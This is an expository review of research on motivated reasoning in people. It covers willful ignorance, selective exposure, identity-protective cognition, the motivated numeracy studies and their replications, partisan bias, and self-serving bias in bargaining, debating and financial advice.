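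In the original experiment, 44 per cent did not look. That figure alone is weak evidence that they were avoiding the information, because a person with no interest in the stranger has no reason to press the button. However, people in another group, who saw all the payments from the start in the situation where the players' interests conflict, were more generous. Some of those who chose not to look would evidently have given up the dollar if they had known the payments.

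*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. Forty per cent avoided the information, and people were 15.6 percentage points less likely to be generous when they could remain ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences. If the people who looked would have acted the same way when told, the whole fall came from the other 40 per cent, whose rate of generosity was about 39 points lower than if they had known.

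Medical Xpress (2023) reports that people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 points more likely to be generous. Vu and colleagues think this is because some people are generous mainly to keep a good opinion of themselves, and ignorance lets them keep it without being generous. But the 7-point difference could arise just because kinder people choose to learn more often. The 39-point difference is harder to explain unless people use ignorance as an excuse, since it comes from comparing the same sort of people with and without the information.

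People might also fail to press the button because they are lazy or not paying attention. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, consider this a plausible explanation for a sizable part of the ignorance. In the 14 studies for which they had figures, between 16 and 73 per cent of people stayed ignorant. The rate falls sharply if people have to choose between knowing and not knowing, and falls further if they see the payments unless they ask not to. Some studies of Norwegian samples and some experiments with donations found no effect.

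Laziness cannot fully explain why people avoid information. Grossman and van der Weele found that more people looked at the payments after making their choice than before, although pressing the button took the same effort. Some selfish choosers would also pay to stay ignorant, and others judged a selfish act more harshly if the chooser had known its effect. Ignorance can therefore protect a person's reputation as well as her self-image. A few people instead avoid seeing what generosity would cost them, so that they are not tempted to be selfish.

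### Choosing agreeable sources

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that agrees with what one already thinks. In *Feeling validated versus being correct* (2009), Hart, Albarracín and colleagues pooled experiments that offered people a choice between agreeable and disagreeable material, and found a preference of 0.36 standard deviations for the agreeable kind. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports that the analysis covered 91 studies and translates the result into 1.92 agreeable items chosen for each disagreeable one, which means people chose disagreeable material about a third of the time.

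People may prefer agreeable sources for reasons other than a wish to be right, since they have some reason to distrust a source that contradicts what they already believe, as with the studies of capital punishment. Choosing agreeable material also differs from avoiding disagreeable material. Ehrlich and others (1957) found that people who had just bought a car preferred advertisements for their own model but did not particularly avoid those for cars they had considered and rejected.

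Two experiments that Golman and colleagues describe give better evidence of a motive. Brock and Balloun (1967) played people speeches about smoking and cancer through static, which listeners could briefly clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed more to hear a speech denying the link than one asserting it, and non-smokers did the reverse. The smokers may have pressed more for the denial because they found it more credible, but someone who doubts a speech can still want to know what it says.

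Scherer, Windschitl and Smith (2013) found that prior beliefs were an unlikely explanation for people's preference for agreeable information. They asked people which of two artworks other students would prefer. Some people could not see the works and had to pick between the labels A and B. Everyone could then read other students' comments, after a preview that showed which work each comment concerned and whether it was favourable. People preferred comments that praised the work they had picked, and those who had picked blindly did so just as much as those who had seen the works. People who guessed had no reason to think the agreeable comments were more accurate. They may have wanted to be right, but a habit of looking for confirming instances would produce the same choices.

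Being in a group can strengthen people's preference for information that supports their view. Schulz-Hardt and others (2000) gave German managers a case about whether a firm should relocate, then put them in groups of five that could ask for further arguments on either side. Both unanimous and divided groups asked for more arguments supporting the majority view than opposing it. The imbalance was greatest when all five agreed and smallest when two dissented.

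### When people want unwelcome news

People are more willing to hear bad news if they can use it. Albarracín, speaking to the University of Illinois News Bureau, gave the examples of a buyer who has a house inspected even though she loves it and a patient who seeks a second opinion even though he likes his surgeon.

People are much more willing to learn about a health risk when they can do something about it. Yaniv, Benador and Sagi (2004) asked people whether they would take tests for various hypothetical conditions. Between 33 and 47 per cent said yes when no treatment was available, and 80 to 93 per cent when there was one. How common the condition was and how accurate the test was made no difference. The effect of treatment does not show that feelings matter, because someone who cares only about outcomes would also value a test more if it could lead to a cure. But Ferrer and others (2015)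 found that people who expected bad news to devastate them were less keen to know their risk, unless they believed they could reduce it.

Fear may lead people to put off a diagnosis even when the disease can be treated. Caplan (1995) found that women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing. In the Huntington study, by contrast, worsening symptoms led people to take the test, although nothing could cure them. One difference is that a woman with a breast lump may still hope it is harmless, whereas some people with Huntington's sought the test to prove what they already knew, for example to claim disability benefits.

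Curiosity can make people want news they cannot use. Ganguly and Tasoff gave each student two sealed envelopes, one with a 10 per cent chance of holding 10 dollars and the other with a 10 per cent chance of holding 100. Students could open them at the end of the session or pay 50 cents to open one early. For the larger prize, 43 per cent paid to open the envelope early and 25 per cent paid to delay opening it. When they repeated the experiment with 99 people who could see the banknotes and rolled the dice themselves, only 13 per cent paid to learn early about either prize. Ganguly and Tasoff suspect people spent less because the experimenters were standing nearby.

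Those who choose uncertainty may also be wrong about how it will feel. Smith and others (2009) followed patients for six months after bowel surgery that left them with an external bag. Patients whose operation was permanent grew steadily happier, until they were about as happy as the general population. Patients who might later have the operation reversed started out slightly happier, but grew less and less happy while they waited.

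## Defending the beliefs of one's group

A student who pays to avoid a herpes result is mainly protecting her own peace of mind, but her opinions about guns or the climate can also affect what other people think of her. Judging facts in a way that keeps other people's good opinion is called identity-protective cognition, and Kahan and his colleagues attributed the disagreements about the protest video to it. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) describes the bias in terms of Bayes' rule. Kahan argues that when a position on some fact has become a badge of group membership, people no longer base the likelihood ratio of new evidence on its real strength. They give the evidence more weight if accepting it would bring their beliefs closer to those of their group.

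Few factual beliefs become signs of group membership. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) point out in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that Americans split along political lines over whether humans are warming the planet and whether concealed handguns increase crime, but not over whether antibiotics work.

### Why it looks like confirmation bias

A person with confirmation bias decides how much weight to give new evidence (its likelihood ratio) based on what he already believes. In Kahan's example, a man convinced that humans are not warming the planet hears that the National Academy of Sciences disagrees, concludes that its members know little about the climate, and ignores its report. A man protecting his identity would do the same, because his prior belief usually matches his group's position. Kahan calls the link between prior belief and weight spurious here, because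 the wish to agree with the group produces both.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed people the credentials of scientists, such as a professor of meteorology at MIT with a doctorate from Harvard. They told half that the scientist thought a risk was high, and the other half that he thought it was low. People were more likely to call him an expert if he took the position most common among those who shared their cultural outlook. But many of them probably held that position already, so confirmation bias would explain the result just as well.

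To separate motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, an experimenter has to change what a fact means for the group without changing people's prior beliefs. Kahan and others tried this in 2015 with articles about geoengineering, which would counter warming by technical means without limiting emissions. People who favour free markets tend to doubt climate change, but they rated the evidence for it as much stronger after reading about geoengineering. People suspicious of markets found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for stricter limits. Confirmation bias does not predict these shifts, because a remedy for warming is not evidence about its cause.

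The result suggests that something besides prior belief affects how much weight people give the evidence, but it may not be group identity. A man who dislikes regulation for his own reasons would also find global warming easier to accept if it required no regulation. Or he may suspect campaigners of exaggerating the problem to get stricter rules, and an article that proposes a different remedy gives him less reason for suspicion.

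Kahan also cites experiments on unfamiliar subjects such as nanotechnology. People had no position on its risks beforehand, yet those who read about it divided along political lines. Confirmation bias is a weak explanation for this split because they had no earlier position to confirm, although general beliefs about new technology may have led them to read the same facts differently.

Kahan uses an invented example to show that a widening gap between parties is not enough evidence for his theory. Three Democrats and three Republicans read a study whose result is three times as likely if humans are warming the planet as if they are not. All six agree about its strength, but two of the Republicans had already read it and taken it into account. The average probability that the Democrats give to human-caused warming rises from 64 to 81 per cent, while the Republicans' average stays at 26. The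 gap grows from 38 points to 55, although nobody has engaged in motivated reasoning. He therefore recommends experiments like *They Saw a Protest*, which vary what the same evidence means for a group.

### Whether it pays to agree with one's friends

Kahan holds that identity-protective cognition can be "perfectly rational" for the person who does it. The argument has four steps:

1. An ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate or on policy.
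2. Being wrong about it therefore costs her nothing.
3. Disagreeing with her group could cost her the trust of her friends, her reputation or even work.
4. So she does better to read the evidence in a way that keeps her in agreement with the group.

If everyone defends their group's beliefs, the country cannot agree on the facts it needs to make policy, and everyone is worse off. No single person can prevent that by reasoning better, so each still has an incentive to side with their group. Kahan and colleagues compare this problem to the overuse of common land.

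The first premise is reasonable for climate change but weaker for facts that also guide private choices. A man who wrongly believes that a gun will make his home safer may buy one. The premise does not hold for a minister or a regulator, whose opinion can change policy.

The third premise has a gap, because friends can only punish opinions they know about, and a woman who doubts her group's view could keep quiet. Von Hippel and Trivers would answer that a sincere believer has nothing to hide, but staying silent about nuclear waste is not very hard. Kahan and colleagues also did not measure how often people lose friends for disagreeing with their group.

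Even if agreeing with their group benefits people, that may not be why they agree. *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) notes that supporters of different parties also have different priors, trust different people and encounter different information. Any of these would lead friends to share opinions without anybody fearing rejection. Williams, a philosopher, still thinks that partisans' reasoning is motivated, but by a wish to advocate for their party rather than to be accepted, which makes them something like its press secretaries. If so, a voter would be expected to defend her party's record even on points where none of her friends would mind her doubts.

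Williams also notes that a belief can be rational in the sense that it serves a person's practical ends, yet irrational in the sense that it ignores the evidence. Kahan's argument, if its premises hold, shows only that identity-protective cognition is rational in the practical sense.

### One table about skin cream and gun control

If people benefit from agreeing with their group, those who reason well have the same incentive to agree as everyone else and are better able to act on it. Kahan and colleagues tested this prediction against the popular view that people disagree about science because they understand it poorly.

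In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then saw a table of results from a fictitious study. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives the figures:

| | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| With the treatment | 223 | 75 |
| Without the treatment | 107 | 21 |

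Some people read that the treatment was a new cream and the outcome was whether a rash got better or worse. Others read that the treatment was a ban on carrying concealed handguns and the outcome was whether a city's crime rose or fell. The experimenters also swapped the column headings, so that the cream and the ban each worked in one version and did harm in the other.

The treatment made the first outcome less likely. That outcome occurred in 223 of 298 cases with the treatment, or 75 per cent, and in 107 of 128 cases without it, or 84 per cent. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that anyone who only compared 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, would conclude the opposite.

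Overall, 59 per cent of people gave the wrong answer. In the skin-cream versions, numeracy helped and politics made no meaningful difference. About 75 per cent of the top tenth in numeracy were right. In the gun versions, only 57 per cent of the top tenth were right, and people did better when the right answer suited their politics. That advantage was 25 percentage points among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points among those who had answered seven correctly. This finding is known as motivated numeracy.

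Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people who get a welcome answer from a glance at the table stop there, however good they are with numbers. People who get an unwelcome answer look for a mistake in it, and the numerate are more likely to find one. Numeracy therefore helps mainly when the right answer is welcome.

The evidence for this is weaker than the two headline figures suggest. The two advantages differ by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 either way, so the difference could be as small as 4. Only about a tenth of the sample scored seven or more, and about half of those people saw a table about guns. The estimate for these roughly 55 people depends partly on a model fitted to everyone else.

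Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, report an objection from Baron and Jost (2019) and others that it is reasonable to consult one's prior beliefs when reading data. People may also misunderstand the question and say what they think is true about gun laws instead of what the table shows. Surprise alone could produce the whole pattern. Someone who believes that gun bans reduce crime has reason to check a table that seems to show the opposite, whatever she would like to be true, and if she is numerate she will find her mistake. The skin-cream versions cannot rule this out, because nobody had prior beliefs about the cream.

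### Attempts to repeat the result

Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they had failed to find motivated numeracy. A guest post on Kahan's blog, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), questioned whether their experiment was close enough to the original to count as a replication. Kahan and Peters argued that a proper test needs a large sample typical of Americans. Kahan had already objected to studies using Mechanical Turk, arguing that the few conservatives who work there are probably unlike conservatives elsewhere.

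Baker and colleagues recruited 1,202 participants on Mechanical Turk. Each solved six problems, and participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better on both welcome and unwelcome problems, so numeracy did not widen the gap. But Baker and colleagues had mistakenly chosen numbers for which comparing the two figures in the first row always gave the right answer, so people who stopped at a first glance were often correct. Kahan's explanation depends on people being tempted by a wrong answer at first glance. Because that temptation was largely missing, the study is a weak test of his explanation.

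Researchers disagree about how to describe the results of *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021). Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, say the study found no support for motivated numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count its results as mixed. By their tally, one independent team had reproduced the original finding, with Australians, while six had failed and three had mixed results.

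Stagnaro and colleagues then ran the test that Kahan and Peters had asked for. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original researchers had agreed that it was representative enough. They used the original numbers and five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped by almost the same amount whether or not the right answer suited them (0.111 and 0.110 on the study's scale).

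On gun control, the original subject, the result went in the opposite direction. Politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half, though the contrast between the halves was not statistically reliable. Each subject had only about 470 readers, fewer than the 550 or so who saw a gun table in the original experiment. So Stagnaro and colleagues have much stronger evidence about political subjects in general than about gun control. The 9.3-point effect of politics fell only to 8.1 when they took people's prior beliefs into account, so priors, at least as they measured them, do not explain most of it.

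In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) gave Americans information of limited accuracy about political questions and compared their final beliefs with those that Bayes' rule required. They measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. More analytic people ended up closer to the Bayesian answer, and there was little sign that analytic thinking increased political bias. This is a better test of Baron and Jost's worry because the design allows for each person's prior beliefs.

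In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 504 people in the United Kingdom rate news messages, nearly 5,000 in all. People favoured welcome messages on both political and non-political subjects. Those who did better on cognitive reflection were, if anything, slightly less biased on political subjects, but any link was small. The results for inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a first response, were inconclusive. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* is also inconclusive about whether numeracy affects how strongly people favour their own side.

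Ben Tappin is an author of three of these contrary studies, and Kahan is an author of the original, so the evidence on both sides is less independent than the number of studies suggests. Still, the study with the best sample and the one with the best-controlled design both provide evidence against the claim that good reasoners are more polarised. They do not show that good reasoners are immune, since politics affected people's answers at every level of numeracy in Stagnaro's experiment.

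### Partisan bias across many experiments

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments with 18,815 Americans to find out whether conservatives are more biased than liberals. In each experiment, people judged information that was identical except for which political side it favoured. For instance, the experimenters might reverse a study's conclusion, or say that Democrats rather than Republicans had proposed a welfare policy.

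Ditto and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.245 between people's ratings of information and whether it suited their politics. If half the people saw welcome information and half unwelcome, the two groups' ratings would differ by about half a standard deviation. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, too close to tell apart. The size of the bias varied widely, and the researchers estimate that the true correlation in a particular setting could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.49. The nine unpublished studies averaged 0.139, compared with 0.266 for the published ones. A statistical test found no sign of missing studies, but this gap suggests that the overall average may be somewhat high.

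Baron and Jost's objection applies here too, and Ditto and colleagues had anticipated it. They admitted that explanations based on prior beliefs are very hard to rule out. To make such explanations less plausible, they included only experiments in which the two versions of the information matched closely and people judged the information itself, not just the general question behind it.

The second precaution is less effective than it seems, because people's prior beliefs also affect how sound they think a study is, as with the student who was 95 per cent sure about deterrence. Even when the wording is matched, a party's endorsement can still be a useful shortcut, as it may have been in the study of the energy law, and 27 of the 51 experiments varied the source. So although the pooled figure is a good measure of how differently partisans judge the same material, it doesn't reliably show how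 much of the difference comes from wishes. Celniker and Ditto later ran experiments to try to fill this gap.

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) removed group differences in prior beliefs by using invented groups instead of political parties. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they gave more than 600 Americans a sham personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged whether statements were true, such as the claim that Spain had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

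Hubeny and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true statements from false ones from how readily they accept statements at all. Suppose a woman accepts 70 per cent of true statements and 40 per cent of false ones. If she only becomes readier to say yes, those figures might rise to 78 and 50 while her ability to tell true from false stays the same. The study found this kind of difference, with people having a lower threshold for accepting statements that favoured their team and a higher one for statements that did not.

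Random assignment means that Team Spain knew no more about Spain than Team Greece did, so differences in knowledge cannot explain the result. It is good evidence that taking a side can be enough to bias judgement. It gives less support to Kahan's argument about the social penalties for dissent, because participants would not lose friends by doubting Spain's record of Nobel Prizes. It fits better with Williams's account, in which partisans simply want to speak up for their side. Some participants may also have guessed what the experimenters expected from people on a team and answered accordingly.

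### Loyal answers and payment for accuracy

All of these experiments record what people say, and someone may give a loyal answer without believing it. A Republican asked whether incomes fell under President Obama may say yes just to express disapproval of him. Political scientists call this partisan cheerleading, and it makes the gap between the parties' answers larger than the gap between their beliefs. This is a particular problem for Kahan's theory, because people can win their friends' approval by what they say, whether or not they believe it.

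Paying for correct answers narrowed the gap between the parties in the two American studies that Little cites, perhaps because it gave people a reason to stop giving insincere answers that favoured their party. But people may also have believed their original answers and reconsidered them when money was at stake. Someone who distrusts official statistics might even move away from his real opinion because he knows which answer will earn the money. The narrowing therefore cannot show how much of the original gap was insincere.

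Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina added payment to the numeracy experiment in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*. Stagnaro and colleagues list this study among the six that failed to find motivated numeracy.

In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) recruited 990 Americans on Mechanical Turk and paid them throughout. They estimated how likely certain political statements were to be true, then gave a new estimate after each of four computer signals. Each signal had a 75 per cent chance of being right. The table gives the average estimates, in per cent, before the first signal and after the last.

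| Statement | Truth | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income fell by more than 4 per cent from 2009 to 2012, under Obama | True | 50, then 70 | 63, then 74 |
| Abortion rates fell more under Reagan than under Clinton | False | 56, then 35 | 61, then 37 |
| Kerry won less than 48 per cent of the votes cast for him and Bush in 2004 | False | 61, then 35 | 69, then 40 |
| The federal debt more than doubled under Reagan | True | 64, then 66 | 58, then 69 |
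| Unemployment rose by more than a point in George W. Bush's first term | True | 75, then 82 | 69, then 79 |
| Romney won less than 48 per cent of the votes cast for him and Obama in 2012 | False | 80, then 50 | 68, then 51 |

Before the signals in Hill's experiment, each party's supporters gave higher estimates to the statements that suited them, by about 8 points on average, so payment had not removed the partisan gap. After four signals the gap was about 2 points, and both parties had moved towards the truth on every statement. The parties nearly converged, although Kahan (2016) predicted that opposing groups would not do so however much valid evidence they received, unless something changed what their identities had at stake.

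People learned slowly, however. They responded to signals 73 per cent as strongly as Bayes' rule requires, with 106 per cent for signals that agreed with their first estimate and 59 per cent for signals that disagreed. They also kept only about 60 per cent of the weight of their previous belief, which partly offset this bias. By Hill's estimates, someone who starts at 70 per cent moves to about 83 after a signal that agrees, where Bayes' rule gives 88, and falls to about 47 after one that disagrees, where Bayes' rule gives 44.

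The payments in Hill's study were small. A participant stated how likely she thought a statement was to be true, say 70 per cent, and a computer drew a number from 0 to 100. If the number was higher than 70, she got that percentage chance of a prize. If it was lower, she won the prize if the statement was true. Reporting her real belief gave her the best chance of winning. If she believed 70 but said 90 to cheer for her party, her chance fell by 2 percentage points, which with a prize of ten cents per round lost her a fifth of a cent on average. Some of the 8-point gap may therefore still have been cheering, although Thaler's participants, who also earned more by being accurate, favoured their party's news as well.

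Some of the bias in Hill's experiment probably had nothing to do with politics. People who identified with a party were no more biased than independents once he took their first estimates into account. In a second experiment, with 395 people, he added a question about the length of a January day in Doha, Qatar. People again responded more strongly to signals that agreed with their first guess. The extra response was 0.31, compared with 0.44 for political facts, and the difference between the two was not statistically reliable. Hardly anyone can have wanted a particular answer to the Doha question, so this looks like plain confirmation bias.

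Kahan could reply that the signals came from a computer with no political side, so people had no scientist or newspaper to distrust. He could also point out that the bias was larger among self-described liberals and conservatives than among moderates, and larger among people who vote in primary elections. These people's opinions are the most likely to mark them as members of a group. Even they moved towards the truth, but more slowly when the signals went against them.

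## What happens when people take a side before seeing the evidence

Hill's participants had chosen their own parties, and studies of working lawyers have a similar problem. Lawyers tend to predict results that favour their own side, but Spamann (2024), following Eigen and Listokin (2012), points out that lawyers have some choice about which side to work for. A lawyer who represents an injured motorcyclist may have taken the case because it looked strong.

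An experimenter can remove this explanation by tossing a coin to decide who will argue for the motorcyclist, much as Klein and Kunda randomly assigned the trivia player to be a partner or an opponent. Any difference in judgement between the sides must then come from being on a side. Wishes may still not be the cause, because having a side also changes what people look for in the evidence and what they think others expect them to say.

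### A lawsuit with the roles drawn by lot

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with various colleagues, ran a bargaining game of this kind. It went as follows:

1. Two players read the same 27 pages of testimony, taken from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for 100,000 dollars. One plays the plaintiff and the other the defendant.
2. Each predicts what a judge awarded after reading the same pages, and says what settlement would be fair. An accurate prediction earns a small reward.
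3. They have 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal costs each of them 5,000 dollars in legal fees.
4. If they fail, the defendant pays the judge's award, which was 30,560 dollars.

The sums were converted into a few real dollars or course marks. The first version, published in 1993, had 160 participants. Plaintiffs predicted an award about $14,500 higher than defendants did and considered a fair settlement to be about $17,700 higher, according to *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which compares such experiments.

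Players whose predictions were further apart were also less likely to settle. That does not show that the bias prevented a deal, since a quarrelsome person might both expect a lot and refuse to compromise. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), therefore varied when people learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their predictions, just before they began to negotiate. The economist David Autor explains in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), that it should be easier to read a file in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

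Pairs who knew their roles first had a gap between their two predictions of the judge's decision that was about 25,500 dollars wider. These pairs also failed to settle more often, although everybody had a role and the same money at stake by the time they negotiated. Once the analysis allowed for the difference in predictions, the timing of the roles no longer seemed to matter, which suggests that the timing affected bargaining by changing what people expected from the judge.

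Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found smaller effects. The effect on predictions was 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original, and the effect on ideas of fairness was 0.65, compared with 1.09.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tried to remove the bias. They had 98 business students play the game in pairs and asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before making predictions.

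| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between plaintiff's and defendant's predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The instructions also warned people that judges' rulings are often worse than disputants expect, which strongly hinted that they should predict a less favourable ruling. But in an earlier experiment Babcock and Loewenstein only told people about the bias, and this changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. People thought the bias would affect their opponents but not them. So the listing probably accounts for most of the effect.

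Across both groups, the two players' predictions differed by 6,562 dollars on average in the 39 pairs who settled and by 41,800 in the 10 who did not. Even the larger gap should not have ruled out a deal. Suppose a plaintiff expects an award of 60,000, a defendant expects 20,000, and each would pay 25,000 in fees if the case went to the judge. The plaintiff should accept anything above 35,000 and the defendant should pay anything up to 45,000. A deal that suits both is impossible only if their predictions differ by more than their combined fees of 50,000. The room for agreement shrinks if they delay, because they cannot recover the fees they have already paid. Some players may also have turned down offers that were good for them because they thought the offers unfair.

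The players were students, but earlier research cited by Stark and Milyavsky found the bias, on average, in both lawyers and law students. Stark and Milyavsky's own study gave 468 American law students the role of counsel for one side or the other in a personal injury case. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also describes a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where each side had a self-serving view of what was fair. Nobody assigned those negotiators to their sides, and as Autor notes, they may have had strategic reasons for what they said.

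### Debaters who argue whichever side they are given

Competitive debating routinely assigns sides by lot to people who are good at arguing and badly want to win. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Debaters learned the motion and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare without research, and answered questions just before they spoke. For the motion that the house regrets the EU's freedom of movement, one question was whether more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought that the Schengen area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

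Debaters on the two sides held the same beliefs on average before the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, their average estimates of the probability that the facts favoured the motion differed by 7.2 percentage points. Their estimates of the probability that the proposing side would do better in most of the other rooms, where their own skill played no part, differed by 5.9 points. Schwardmann and colleagues call this effect self-persuasion. The debaters also divided money between charities, one of which was aligned with a side of the motion, but the difference between the two sides was too small to be reliable.

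After an hour of debate, debaters knew more arguments for the other side, but the two sides' beliefs about facts still differed by 5.1 points, and the gap in their confidence was no smaller. At the online tournaments, most of the gap in factual beliefs remained when the debaters answered again on the second day. The gap on facts was about 4 points among experienced debaters and 10 among the less experienced, but the experienced debaters were just as overconfident about their side. When asked to predict the gaps, the judges of the debates expected them and somewhat overestimated the one on facts.

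The effects averaged about a fifth of those in earlier laboratory experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this may be because journals favour large effects and experimenters choose topics on which people are easily swayed. The effect on factual beliefs was still larger than the 4.6-point gap between debaters whose politics suited the motion and those whose politics did not. However, most of the debaters leaned left, so they had less to disagree about than the public does.

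Debaters whose beliefs fit the side they drew scored higher, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect. Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes a related experiment in which people became more confident about their test results when told they could earn money by persuading others. That confidence made people more persuasive.

### Advisers who learn of their commission

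Gneezy and others (2020) applied the timing design of Babcock's experiment to financial advice. Their 900 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, advised a client about two investments and earned a commission if they recommended a particular one. Some learned about the commission before they reviewed the investments and some afterwards. According to Schwardmann and colleagues' summary, the share of advisers who believed that the client would prefer the investment that earned the commission was 34 percentage points higher when they learned about the commission first. The advisers were not paid for accurate beliefs, so some may have been justifying advice they knew to be bad. In an experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017), however, advisers who had earned a commission on an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves.

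If knowing the commission first distorts judgement, an honest adviser might prefer to find out later. *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?*, a set of experiments with over 8,900 participants, tested whether people try to limit or preserve their own ability to distort their beliefs. However, Pace and others (2025) found no effect of timing when people were deciding what to buy for themselves.

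### Why the order should not matter

Little and Nunnari used the order in which people receive information as the basis for a general test that does not require the experimenter to know how strong the evidence is. The order does not affect a Bayesian's final belief, even when one piece of information changes the meaning of another. Suppose a voter thinks a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and her party is equally likely to support or oppose it. She also thinks an argument for the proposal is completely reliable if her party supports it and worthless otherwise. If she first hears that her party supports the proposal, she still thinks it is 50 per cent likely to be good, and the argument then takes her to 100. If she hears the argument first, she moves to 75 per cent, and her party's support then takes her to 100. If her party opposes the proposal, she ends at 50 per cent in either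 order.

Taking a side before reading the evidence can shift a person's judgement by leading her to filter what she reads. Suppose she starts at 50 per cent and reads two points for a proposal and two against, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in its own direction. If she counts all four, she stays at 50 per cent. If she already knows that she must argue for the proposal and disregards one of the points against, she ends at odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Learning her side afterwards has less effect, because she has already taken in all four points and would have to go back and dismiss one.

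In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans judged six real state ballot proposals, such as Colorado's 2024 plan for ranked-choice voting. Politicians from both parties had taken each side on every proposal, so Little and Nunnari could truthfully show either two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. People also read a short argument for or against the proposal, and said before and after how likely they would be to vote for it. The second experiment, with another 1,500 people, left out the parties. Everyone read four pieces of information about a proposal and had to write an argument for or against it, with a bonus for being persuasive. Some learned which side they would argue before reading the information, and others learned it after. The table shows the effect on people's stated chance of voting for the proposal, in percentage points.

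| What the experimenters varied | Learned after the other information | Learned before it |
|---|---|---|
| Own party's politicians support the proposal, not oppose it | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| The person must argue for the proposal, not against it | 7.1 | 11.8 |

The parties' endorsements had a large effect, but hearing them first made no difference, and the data rule out an extra effect of much more than one point. People did give higher ratings to arguments that agreed with their own views or their party's, but prior beliefs could explain that, as in the capital punishment experiment.

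Being told which side to argue moved people by 7.1 points when they learned it late, and by 4.7 points more when they learned it early. The pattern appeared among supporters of both parties.

Little and Nunnari acknowledge a limit to the first experiment's finding of no order effect. They needed proposals without a strong party label, and people may not care much whether their party is right about ranked-choice voting. People might care a great deal about abortion, but they would already know the parties' positions. The test would also fail to detect a wish of fixed weight, like that of the woman whose wish doubled her odds.

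### Belief, attention or loyalty

As with partisan cheerleading, people may back their assigned side out of loyalty without believing what they say. To test this, Schwardmann and colleagues varied the prize for accuracy at the online tournaments between 5 and 50 euros. The larger prize did not shrink the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but the data were too noisy to show that the money was responsible. With the larger prize, debaters' biased answers cost them about 2 euros on average, compared with the answers of judges who had no side. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2013) reports that Simon and others told people with assigned roles that the judge had already decided the case. They had nobody left to persuade, but their own verdicts still leaned towards their side. Loyalty alone does not easily explain these findings, though it may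 account for part of the gaps in experiments that did not pay for accuracy.

Selective attention has more support. Before speaking, debaters at the online tournaments could think of about 3.6 arguments for their own side and 2.8 for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues found that this imbalance partly explained the bias. It is sensible for debaters to spend 15 minutes looking for arguments for their own side, but a mistake to forget that they would have a different list if the coin toss had gone the other way.

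Little and Nunnari looked for the same mechanism in three ways. People who knew their side early remembered useful information slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Little and Nunnari also asked people for their opinion after each piece of information. Between the first piece and the last, those who knew they would argue for the proposal moved about 2 points towards it relative to those who knew they would argue against it, which accounts for about half of the order effect. People were also more likely to use helpful points in their written arguments if they had known while reading that the points would help. Little and Nunnari thought of the last two tests after seeing the data, so they call the evidence from those tests suggestive.

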